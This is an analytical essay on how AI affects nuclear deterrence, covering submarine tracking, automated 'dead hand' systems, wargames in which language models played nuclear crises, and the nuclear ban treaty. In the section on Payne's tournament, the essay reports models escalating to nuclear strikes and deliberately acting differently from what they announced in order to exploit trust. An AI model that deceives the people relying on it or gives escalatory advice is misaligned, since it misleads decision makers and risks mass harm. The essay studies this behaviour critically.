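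The sea also makes submarines hard to track. Engine noise becomes hard to distinguish as it travels through churning water, and underwater drones cannot easily transmit what they record. A drone following a submarine must also be quiet, carry enough power to keep up, and avoid detection. Horowitz judges that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI. He acknowledges that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

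A state hiding its nuclear forces can also use AI. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Geist, who helped raise the alarm in 2018, has since argued that AI may help deception as much as detection. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

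Decoys protect hidden forces well against better sensors, but poorly if information that distinguishes them from the real forces leaks. Suppose four submarines hide among twelve convincing decoys, and the attacker can find all sixteen objects but destroy only eight. The chance that it hits all four submarines is less than 4%. But if the attacker secretly learns to tell the decoys apart, it can destroy all four and still have weapons left.

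It is less clear whether a world full of deception would be peaceful. Geist thinks it looks incompatible with the usual Western idea of strategic stability, but that "it is far from obvious what its consequences may be". An attacker that cannot trust its information about the enemy has less reason to risk a first strike, but the same uncertainty could make governments build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Deception aimed at warning systems or the chain of command is much more dangerous than a false submarine, because it could make a government think that an attack had begun or that its own weapons no longer responded to commands.

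Reliably disarming a major nuclear power with a strike still looks very hard, even with much better AI. The danger is more serious for states with few nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute essay discusses South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons but already plans to hit North Korean missiles with conventional ones. If AI tracking spread to such countries, a small nuclear state would have more potential attackers to fear.

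### How insecurity could lead to automation

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to accept dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command in return for speed. A state that expects some of its submarines to survive an attack has time to check a warning, but one that expects to lose all its nuclear weapons within minutes may want a system that detects an attack and responds without delay.

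Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet, because militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear operations. Governments' statements and weapons programs so far broadly fit his claim. The United States, which has many submarines at sea, said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The head of its bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21 for the same reason. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be tempted by automation too.

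The best-known precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand". By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed, but Russia has reportedly kept it. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. That may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine.

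A dead hand might deter better because an attacker could not escape retaliation by killing the leadership. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats appeared more credible because humans had less control over them. But if such a system cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1% and added a 0.1% yearly chance of launching by mistake, the country would be no safer and its rivals would be in more danger.

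Developers train AI on examples, but there are no records of large nuclear attacks, so they would have to simulate them. This makes mistakes likely, because an algorithm might perform perfectly in every simulation and still misread something that nobody had thought to include, as the Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight for missile launches in 1983.

A person in charge may still miss such errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable information.

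Horowitz thinks this danger is greatest early on, when people expect a technology to do more than it can. After a few accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should come closer to matching the technology's actual performance. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. But nuclear commanders cannot gain experience of the event that matters most, and a single early mistake could be catastrophic. Researchers have begun using simulated crises to study how language models would behave as advisers.

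Autocrats have a further motive to automate because they often distrust their officers, and a machine will not refuse an order to launch. But automation would also remove officers who, like Petrov, might question a false alarm.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Arms Control Today, Kimball calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed what it means or how to enforce it. A person could make the final decision and still rely entirely on an algorithm's warning of incoming missiles. Kimball suggests that nuclear powers should also abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would leave more time to check such warnings. Horowitz argues that the states least confident in their weapons would gain most from automation and so would be the least willing to sign an agreement.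 An agreement might therefore bind mainly the states that were unlikely to automate anyway.

### What an AI lead is worth

Goldstein and Salib argue that the most important element of the race for artificial general intelligence is nuclear deterrence rather than AI itself. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, because its rivals could still destroy it. But if AI breaks deterrence, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins.

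Even in the better case, the side behind in AI would lose a great deal. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over Ukraine. A country with much better AI might win many wars of this kind. Goldstein and Salib doubt that an America behind in AI could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. America would lose much of its power to police the world but could still protect its own territory. This resembles the stability-instability paradox, with AI making smaller wars more attractive to the stronger side. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be the most exposed.

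In the worse case, threatened states would act before they could be disarmed. They might let more commanders launch without permission, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly orders them not to. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state that hides a large stockpile on its own land and threatens to detonate it there, hoping the damage to the climate would reach everyone. Missile defence would be useless against such a threat. All these measures would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, and states might adopt them because they feared a breakthrough that never came.

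AI could also weaken deterrence without ending it. If AI reduced the chance that a rival could retaliate from 99% to 80%, most governments would still be deterred from a deliberate attack, but both sides could become more nervous in a crisis. The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might dominate a rival whose AI was many generations behind, but not one that was a single step behind. The same applies to hiding nuclear forces, because a rival with nearly equal AI could use it to design decoys and protect its command system.

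Under Goldstein and Salib's argument, the leading state has a reason to leave its rivals' nuclear forces alone. But a promise not to hunt missile submarines would be much harder to verify than the 1972 limits on missile defences. Interceptors and their radars were visible to satellites. A navy, however, needs to track ordinary submarines for its own defence, and it could use the same sensors and software to follow the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

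## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI can influence nuclear decisions even in a state that never automates its weapons. Officials can ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what a rival is likely to do and how to respond. Many crises become dangerous when leaders misjudge the other side. A model's advice could make deterrence more stable by correcting those misjudgments, or it could add to them. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises in which researchers let the models make the decisions themselves.

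### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. In rare cases, a model launched nuclear weapons.

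That study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a two-round game about a crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. Aggressiveness varied by model and depended on whether the model first wrote out a discussion among the players. In these discussions the players hardly responded to each other, and the models could not reproduce the effects of the experts' backgrounds and preferences.

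*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University ran with five off-the-shelf models. Schneider co-wrote both 2024 papers, so her account does not independently confirm their findings.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a much longer game in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

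Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had thirty options:

- eight concessions, up to complete surrender
- a return to the positions held before the crisis
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps
- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities

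In Payne's tournament, both sides moved at the same time. When a model chose a nuclear move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher, and the rival could not tell that it was accidental. At 10% per move, twenty nuclear moves have an 88% chance of producing at least one accident (1 − 0.9^20). Accidents occurred in 86% of the tournament's games.

At least one side made a nuclear threat in every game, and both did in 95% of them. Payne also reports that 95% of games reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, and that 76% reached threats of strategic attack. The models differed in how far they went:

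| Model | Games in which it reached the level of a first nuclear strike | Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's count appears to include two steps that rank above a first strike but are only threats. In one game Claude chose to threaten cities and explained that this stayed "below actual nuclear use".

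All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other.

In more than 300 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the original positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Models de-escalated only by using less force.

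GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time (28 in 924). But the deadline games also had more alarming storylines, such as an imminent nuclear attack, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

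### What the models wrote about credibility and deception

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where the nuclear steps begin, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it later. Claude also wrote about reputation much as a Cold War strategist might. It justified one large escalation by warning that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

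Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, at 75%, but this did not deter its rivals in open-ended games. It promised restraint, and they learned that they could escalate without much response.

Payne treats this reasoning as spontaneous, but the game prompted each model to think about deception by requiring it to judge its rival's credibility every turn and to announce its intention separately from its action. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, which encouraged a model in that role to write as Gemini did. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That supports his claim that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would reason without such prompts.

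Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after only 18% of moves at or above the level of a first strike. But according to Payne's description of the turns, each side learned of its rival's announcement only on the following turn, together with the action. A threat could therefore influence the rival's later moves but not the rival's move on the same turn. The games also began after a crisis had broken out, so they cannot be used to measure how often deterrence prevents crises.

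Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, although one side was slowly losing territory. A game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns. In both games, the players rated each other as highly credible, so credibility alone does not explain the difference. The choice of model may explain it, but the scenarios also differed, and with only one game for each pair the result could be chance.

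### What the game rewarded

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that made concessions while its rival kept escalating would lose territory. A threat to destroy cities received its full score only if either side had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave models a reason to use one so that their threats would score in full.

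The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, models were told that allies would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, both sides were told that their rival was preparing a nuclear attack, that waiting meant certain destruction, and that success required decisive nuclear action, so a model that used nuclear weapons was doing what its instructions recommended.

The rules also left out much of what deters a nuclear attack in practice. A game ended as soon as one side's territorial advantage reached a fixed limit, and it counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A state could therefore win by destroying its rival's cities before the rival had another turn. Against a real enemy with missile submarines at sea, the same attack would probably be suicidal. The tournament therefore provides little evidence of how models would behave if they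 expected retaliation.

The models also had nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a program that feels no fear may not share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Human experts in wargames do not risk their lives either, but they can still feel that reluctance. Payne's tournament had no human players, so its results do not measure how much difference that reluctance makes.

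The models' training texts may also have had an influence. Payne mentions Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Thrillers may matter too, since a crisis that ends in quiet compromise is less dramatic. A model might continue a familiar story instead of weighing the consequences of war.

These objections make the percentages a poor guide to real crises, but the experiment still has some value. All three models played under the same scoring rules, yet they behaved very differently. If instructions have such a strong effect, the ones government officials write will matter too. An official who describes a dispute as a last chance to save the nation may get more aggressive advice than one who describes it as a border incident.

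### What newer work adds

Instructions can also restrain a model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The reduction is good evidence that the escalation in earlier games was not fixed, but if behavior is this easy to change, a careless or hawkish user could undo the improvement.

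Other work suggests that some differences between models last. In an earlier study that Payne summarises, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, much as GPT-5.2 later showed restraint in open-ended crises. The three models in the nuclear tournament now have newer versions, which may behave differently.

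### From player to adviser

There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority as it adopts AI. The Pentagon is more interested in planning and intelligence analysis, and used AI for both in the war with Iran.

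The 2024 US-Chinese agreement on human control leaves a gap, because advisers can influence a decision without making it. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, asks in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) whether the requirement to keep a human "in the loop" should also cover target recommendations.

A reported incident from the war with Iran shows how a chatbot's mistake could influence a military decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), reports that American forces prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving intelligence that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to a summary in the Hindustan Times, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified,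 and then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and there were plans for armed personnel to board the ship. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had issued an official statement. If the story is accurate, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's mistake look like finished intelligence.

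In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin argue that better accuracy would not remove the danger, and that AI can send leaders warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can absorb them. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official, perhaps wrongly, takes this as a possible preparation for attack.

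Slovic and Lin also describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered ending a winnable ground war with Iran by a nuclear strike on a city. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. They attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. When the participants later saw both options side by side, only 5.1% chose the larger strike, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. An adviser could therefore influence a leader by choosing which options to present, even if every casualty estimate was correct.

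The figures imply that about 35% chose the smaller strike in the side-by-side comparison, only slightly more than before. The participants also made a hypothetical choice without AI advice, and they had no more at stake than Payne's models did. The experiment is good evidence of a human blind spot, but it does not measure how much AI would worsen it.

Testing AI advice directly requires human decision makers. The European Leadership Network (2026) used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers received uncertain, AI-assisted information. A stronger test would give similar teams the same crisis, some with AI advice and some without, and compare their decisions.

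### Could an adviser prevent a false alarm?

AI could also be used to encourage restraint. War on the Rocks' *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert is false. This is part of what Petrov did in 1983, when he questioned whether a first strike would involve only five missiles.

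The benefit depends partly on how ready the government already is to attack. In the earlier example of a crisis night, an alarm meant a 17% chance that an attack was coming. Suppose a second program rejects 90% of false alarms but also wrongly rejects 5% of real ones. The chance of an attack falls to about 1% if the program rejects the alarm and rises to about 66% if it confirms the alarm.

A government that would strike whenever it put the chance of a real attack above 10% becomes much safer with this help. Its chance of striking by mistake on such a night falls from about 5% to 0.5%. But a government with a 40% threshold, which would have waited after the first alarm, would now strike after a confirmed one, and about a third of confirmed alarms would be false.

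The example assumes the two programs make independent mistakes. If both relied on the same satellite, the second might repeat the first one's mistake, and its agreement would make leaders more confident without giving them new evidence.

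## The nuclear ban treaty and the argument that only abolition is safe

Better warnings and advice might make nuclear war less likely, but supporters of abolition hold that such improvements are not enough, because people will eventually use any weapon they keep indefinitely. Most of the world's governments have endorsed abolition by signing or joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so.

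### The case for abolition

In 1995 the Australian government set up the Canberra Commission to propose practical steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. Its members included Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces until 1994. The commission argued in its 1996 report that it "defies credibility" that large numbers of nuclear weapons could be kept for ever and never used, by accident or by decision. Thirty years later Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the TPNW's first review conference, used almost the same words, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

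The argument has three premises:

1. While nuclear weapons exist, there is some chance every year that someone will use them.
2. The harm would be intolerable.
3. Only abolition removes the risk.

Few people dispute that the yearly risk of nuclear war is above zero, given incidents such as the one aboard B-59. Such a war could also do far more harm than any earlier one. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this, but the explosions alone could kill tens of millions.

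The commission also argued that the only remaining military use of nuclear weapons was to deter others from using theirs, a use that would disappear if nobody had any. This does not address Waltz's view that nuclear weapons also prevent conventional wars between great powers.

In March 2025, the TPNW's members went further, objecting in a declaration that deterrence depends on "the very existence of nuclear risk" and that this risk endangers everyone's survival (quoted in Acheson, 2025, *Nuclear Ban Daily, Vol. 5, No. 3*). Jervis's account supports part of this objection, because it holds that deterrence relies on a real danger that a crisis will get out of control.

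But the danger per year can fall even if each crisis stays as dangerous as before. Suppose a serious crisis between nuclear powers comes once in twenty years on average and has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear use. Leaving aside accidents in quieter times, the risk is 0.1% a year. If equally dangerous crises came once in two hundred years, the annual risk would fall to 0.01%.

### How yearly risks add up

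The chance of at least one nuclear use over a century, if the risk is constant, is

1 − (1 − r)^100

where r is the risk each year. A risk of 1% a year gives 63%, and 0.1% gives about 10%. Hellman's range for one route to nuclear war, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, would become 2% to 39%. Over a long enough time any constant risk approaches certainty, which is the mathematical core of the commission's argument.

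The result is different if the risk falls. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. The yearly risks then add up to 10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ...), or 20%. The chance of at least one nuclear use never exceeds about 18%, however long the weapons exist. It is slightly lower than the sum because the sum counts histories with more than one nuclear use more than once.

A slower decline may not be enough. If the yearly risk is 1% in the first decade, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the risk falls towards zero, but nuclear use is still certain eventually.

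| Yearly risk | Chance of use within a century | Chance of use within a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| Always 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 18% | 18% |
| 1% at first, then a half, a third, a quarter of that in later decades | 25% | 41% |

A risk above zero does not make nuclear use inevitable. Nuclear use is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

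Keeping that sum small for ever would be difficult. Every generation of leaders would have to manage the weapons more safely than the last. If the risk rose to 1% a year for just one decade in each century, eventual use would be certain. The expiry of New START and the growth of China's arsenal give little reason to think the risk is now halving every decade.

More than half of the 18% falls in the first ten years, so measures that work quickly matter a great deal even to people who want abolition. The Canberra Commission set no deadline for reaching zero, but it wanted governments to immediately take missiles off alert and remove their warheads.

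### Schelling's nervous world

The same test applies to abolition, because a disarmed world would have its own yearly risk. Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). Disarmament cannot erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so it changes how long a state would need to get one. In a serious crisis, each government would wonder whether its rival had already started to rearm. Both would have reason to start early, because a government that started late could face an enemy with the only nuclear weapons in the world.

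Schelling returned to the subject in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), two years after Henry Kissinger and three other former American officials endorsed abolition. He wrote that in a world without these weapons "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because a dozen or so countries would have plans to rebuild them at short notice and to destroy each other's nuclear facilities first.

But a small lead in building warheads matters most when arsenals are smallest. A state that starts building a month before its rival gains almost nothing if both already have 5,000 warheads, but it could gain a monopoly if both have none. It could then use its first bombs to destroy the rival's factories, or threaten to. Knowing this, the slower state might attack the faster one's factories with conventional missiles before the first bomb was ready. A crisis between them would then be less stable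 than one between two states that both had missile submarines at sea.

### Could the ability to rebuild deter?

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell agreed that nobody could unlearn how to make nuclear weapons, but thought this made a disarmed world possible. A state that broke the agreement would know that its victims could rebuild their weapons and retaliate. "Factory would deter factory," he wrote. He proposed that states stay ready to rearm within an agreed period and keep defences against the few weapons a cheating state might hide. In the 1990s, Michael Mazarr developed a related idea he called virtual nuclear arsenals, in which states would have no assembled weapons but would keep the means to assemble them.

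Like a second-strike force, the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons deters an attack only if it would survive one. Suppose a state secretly builds five bombs, and its victim can make weapons at ten separate sites. Even if every bomb destroys a site, the victim has five left where it can build weapons to retaliate. If the victim has only one site, a single bomb can destroy its ability to do so.

The sites would also have to be hard to find, but inspectors need to know where they are to confirm that nobody is building weapons there, and a list of their locations would help an attacker. The time needed to rebuild weapons is also a problem. If states could rebuild in a week, an attacker would have to take retaliation seriously, but inspectors would have only days to detect cheating. If rebuilding took two years, a government might hope to win a conventional war before its enemy could rearm.

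South Asia offers a partial test of Schell's plan. By 1990 India and Pakistan were both thought able to assemble nuclear weapons quickly, though neither had an open arsenal. A crisis over Kashmir that year ended without war, which the political scientist Devin Hagerty credited to each side's belief that the other could produce a bomb. But historians dispute how close the two came to fighting, and the weapons may have been much nearer to completion than Schell's plan would allow. The arrangement ended in 1998, when both countries tested nuclear weapons, and they then built arsenals openly.

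### Is the disarmed world safer?

Suppose that in a disarmed world there is a 5% chance each year that some state tries to build nuclear weapons, and a 10% chance that such an attempt ends in nuclear use. The yearly risk of nuclear use is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which adds up to 39% over a century. Keeping the weapons would be more dangerous than this if it carried a risk of 1% a year (63% over a century), but much safer if the risk were 0.1% a year (10%).

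These inputs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If inspections cut the chance of breakout to 1% a year, the risk over a century falls to about 10%. If instead Schelling is right about the rush to strike first, and half of all breakout attempts end in nuclear use, the risk rises to 92%. Nobody has observed a world that gave up nuclear weapons, so there is even less evidence for these figures than for the risk under deterrence.

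The comparison also treats every nuclear war as equally bad. A war between states that had just rebuilt a few bombs might kill two million people, while one between today's arsenals might kill 500 million. Then a 39% risk in the disarmed world means about 800,000 expected deaths over a century, and a 10% risk in the armed world means about 50 million. This may be the best reply to Schelling, because it favours abolition even if nuclear use becomes more likely. The reply is weaker if breakout leads all sides to rebuild large arsenals before fighting.

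The comparison should also include conventional war. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons restrain great powers, abolition could make a war like the Second World War more likely. If it raised the yearly chance of a conventional war that kills 60 million people from 0.1% to 0.5%, it would add about 18 million expected deaths over a century and cancel more than a third of the gain. Both sides would also have a strong reason to rebuild nuclear weapons during such a war.

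In *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), the political scientist Charles Glaser questioned whether abolition could help much even if it were possible. He argued that disarmament is dangerous when relations between the major powers are bad, and that the weapons pose little threat anyway when relations are very good. But accidents can happen even between states on good terms. In January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. Good relations with the United States may have helped him to wait. By 2022 those relations had worsened badly, and both countries still had thousands of warheads.

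### What the treaty forbids and who has joined

The TPNW grew out of frustration with the slow pace of disarmament. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, which shifted attention from the balance between the great powers to the likely victims. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it.

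Members of the treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* adds that members may not allow nuclear weapons on their territory or help anyone else with a forbidden activity. They must assist people harmed by nuclear use or testing in areas under their control, and work to clean up contaminated land there.

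A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty after dismantling its weapons, or it can join first, take them off operational duty immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for the destruction, which they can extend by up to five years. The treaty cannot remove the commitment problem, because a member that is not fighting a war can withdraw with a year's notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

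The treaty entered into force in January 2021. It now has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Members include Austria, Indonesia, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Fifty-five members attended the 2025 meeting, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Another 31 states came as observers, none of them nuclear-armed or in NATO. Germany and Norway, both in NATO, had observed the two earlier meetings.

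### Why nuclear-armed states and their allies refuse

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend to join. They considered it incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. The long peace is weak evidence for that claim and no better evidence that the weapons could be safely eliminated.

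Many American allies refuse to join the TPNW because they rely on the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. A country can belong to the treaty and still be allied with a nuclear power, as the Philippines is through its defence treaty with the United States. But a member could not host American bombs, as several European countries do, or ask another state to threaten nuclear war on its behalf.

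Japan relies on the American nuclear umbrella and declined to observe the 2026 review conference, according to news reports from its opening. Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership* reports that Mabhongo urged such countries to recognise that deterrence "increases the risks of proliferation". States that claim to need nuclear weapons do give others a reason to want them. But the umbrella can also discourage proliferation. Japan has the technology to build a bomb, and it might do so if it lost American protection and still feared China and North Korea.

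Critics also worry that the treaty would put uneven pressure on governments, because campaigners can lobby parliaments and pension funds far more easily in London than in Moscow or Pyongyang. If democracies alone gave up their nuclear weapons, they would face rivals that still had them, which is the worst outcome for any state in Jervis's version of the stag hunt.

Supporters answer that a ban can change behaviour even among states that reject it, by making the weapon disreputable. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines gives this some support, because the United States never joined but largely stopped using the mines. But a norm can weaken when states feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

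Parliamentarians for the TPNW (2025) complain that nuclear-armed states always tell the rest to wait for a "more stable world". In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argues that instability makes abolition more urgent. He is right that tension makes existing arsenals more dangerous, but it would also make states in a disarmed world more likely to build nuclear weapons again. If tension doubled both risks, whichever world was safer before would still be safer, so tension alone does not determine whether states should disarm.

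### Two review conferences in 2026

Most states that want abolition also belong to the older Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons for now but requires them to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus.

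The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, after four weeks of talks. It was the third failure in a row, and the last agreed document dates from 2010. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had repeatedly weakened the draft to seek agreement. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last version no longer accused Iran of breaking its obligations or expressed concern about North Korea's weapons. It also no longer called directly for the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a successor to New START.

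In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that single regional disputes also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. He thinks such conferences should not focus on regional issues. If he is right, the failure does not prove that the nuclear powers would have rejected every step towards disarmament. But a text that dropped even a call for talks offered very little to states that had given up the bomb in return for a promise of disarmament. The NPT remains in force, and its next review is due in 2031.

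The TPNW's first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026, also in New York. No nuclear-armed states attended. Members reaffirmed their commitment to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, and many delegations warned about AI in nuclear command, according to VietnamPlus. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both former sites of nuclear tests, promoted an international trust fund for victims and environmental clean-up, which could help people whether or not a nuclear-armed state ever joins the treaty.

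The conference was due to adopt a political declaration on its last day. Mabhongo told reporters on 3 December that the declaration would again stress the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and would cover help for victims of nuclear tests, a larger role for scientists and the growing nuclear risks linked to AI. Bích Hồng's *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro* also reports that he intended to seek new members among countries that still rely on deterrence.

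In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff told the delegates that this would not be enough. She credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing, but said it had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear powers. She urged its members to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their arsenals and negotiate cuts. She also wanted the five nuclear powers in the NPT to hold technical talks on the risks of AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems. These steps would reduce the danger without requiring any country to trust that its rivals had given up all their nuclear weapons.

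Reaching zero would require a way to check that no state had secretly kept a few weapons. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026) explains that the TPNW's members are still discussing which institutions and technologies could do this if a nuclear-armed state joined. If inspectors missed 1% of an arsenal of 5,000 warheads, 50 would remain. These could decide a war against a rival that had destroyed all of its own, though they would hardly matter against one that still had thousands.

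## The Baruch Plan and the problem of trust between rivals

The danger of hidden bombs already worried negotiators in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That June, the American government offered to give up its weapons if an international authority took control of atomic energy in every country. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its weapons before international control began. Neither government accepted the other's order of steps, and both continued their weapons programs.

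### The American offer

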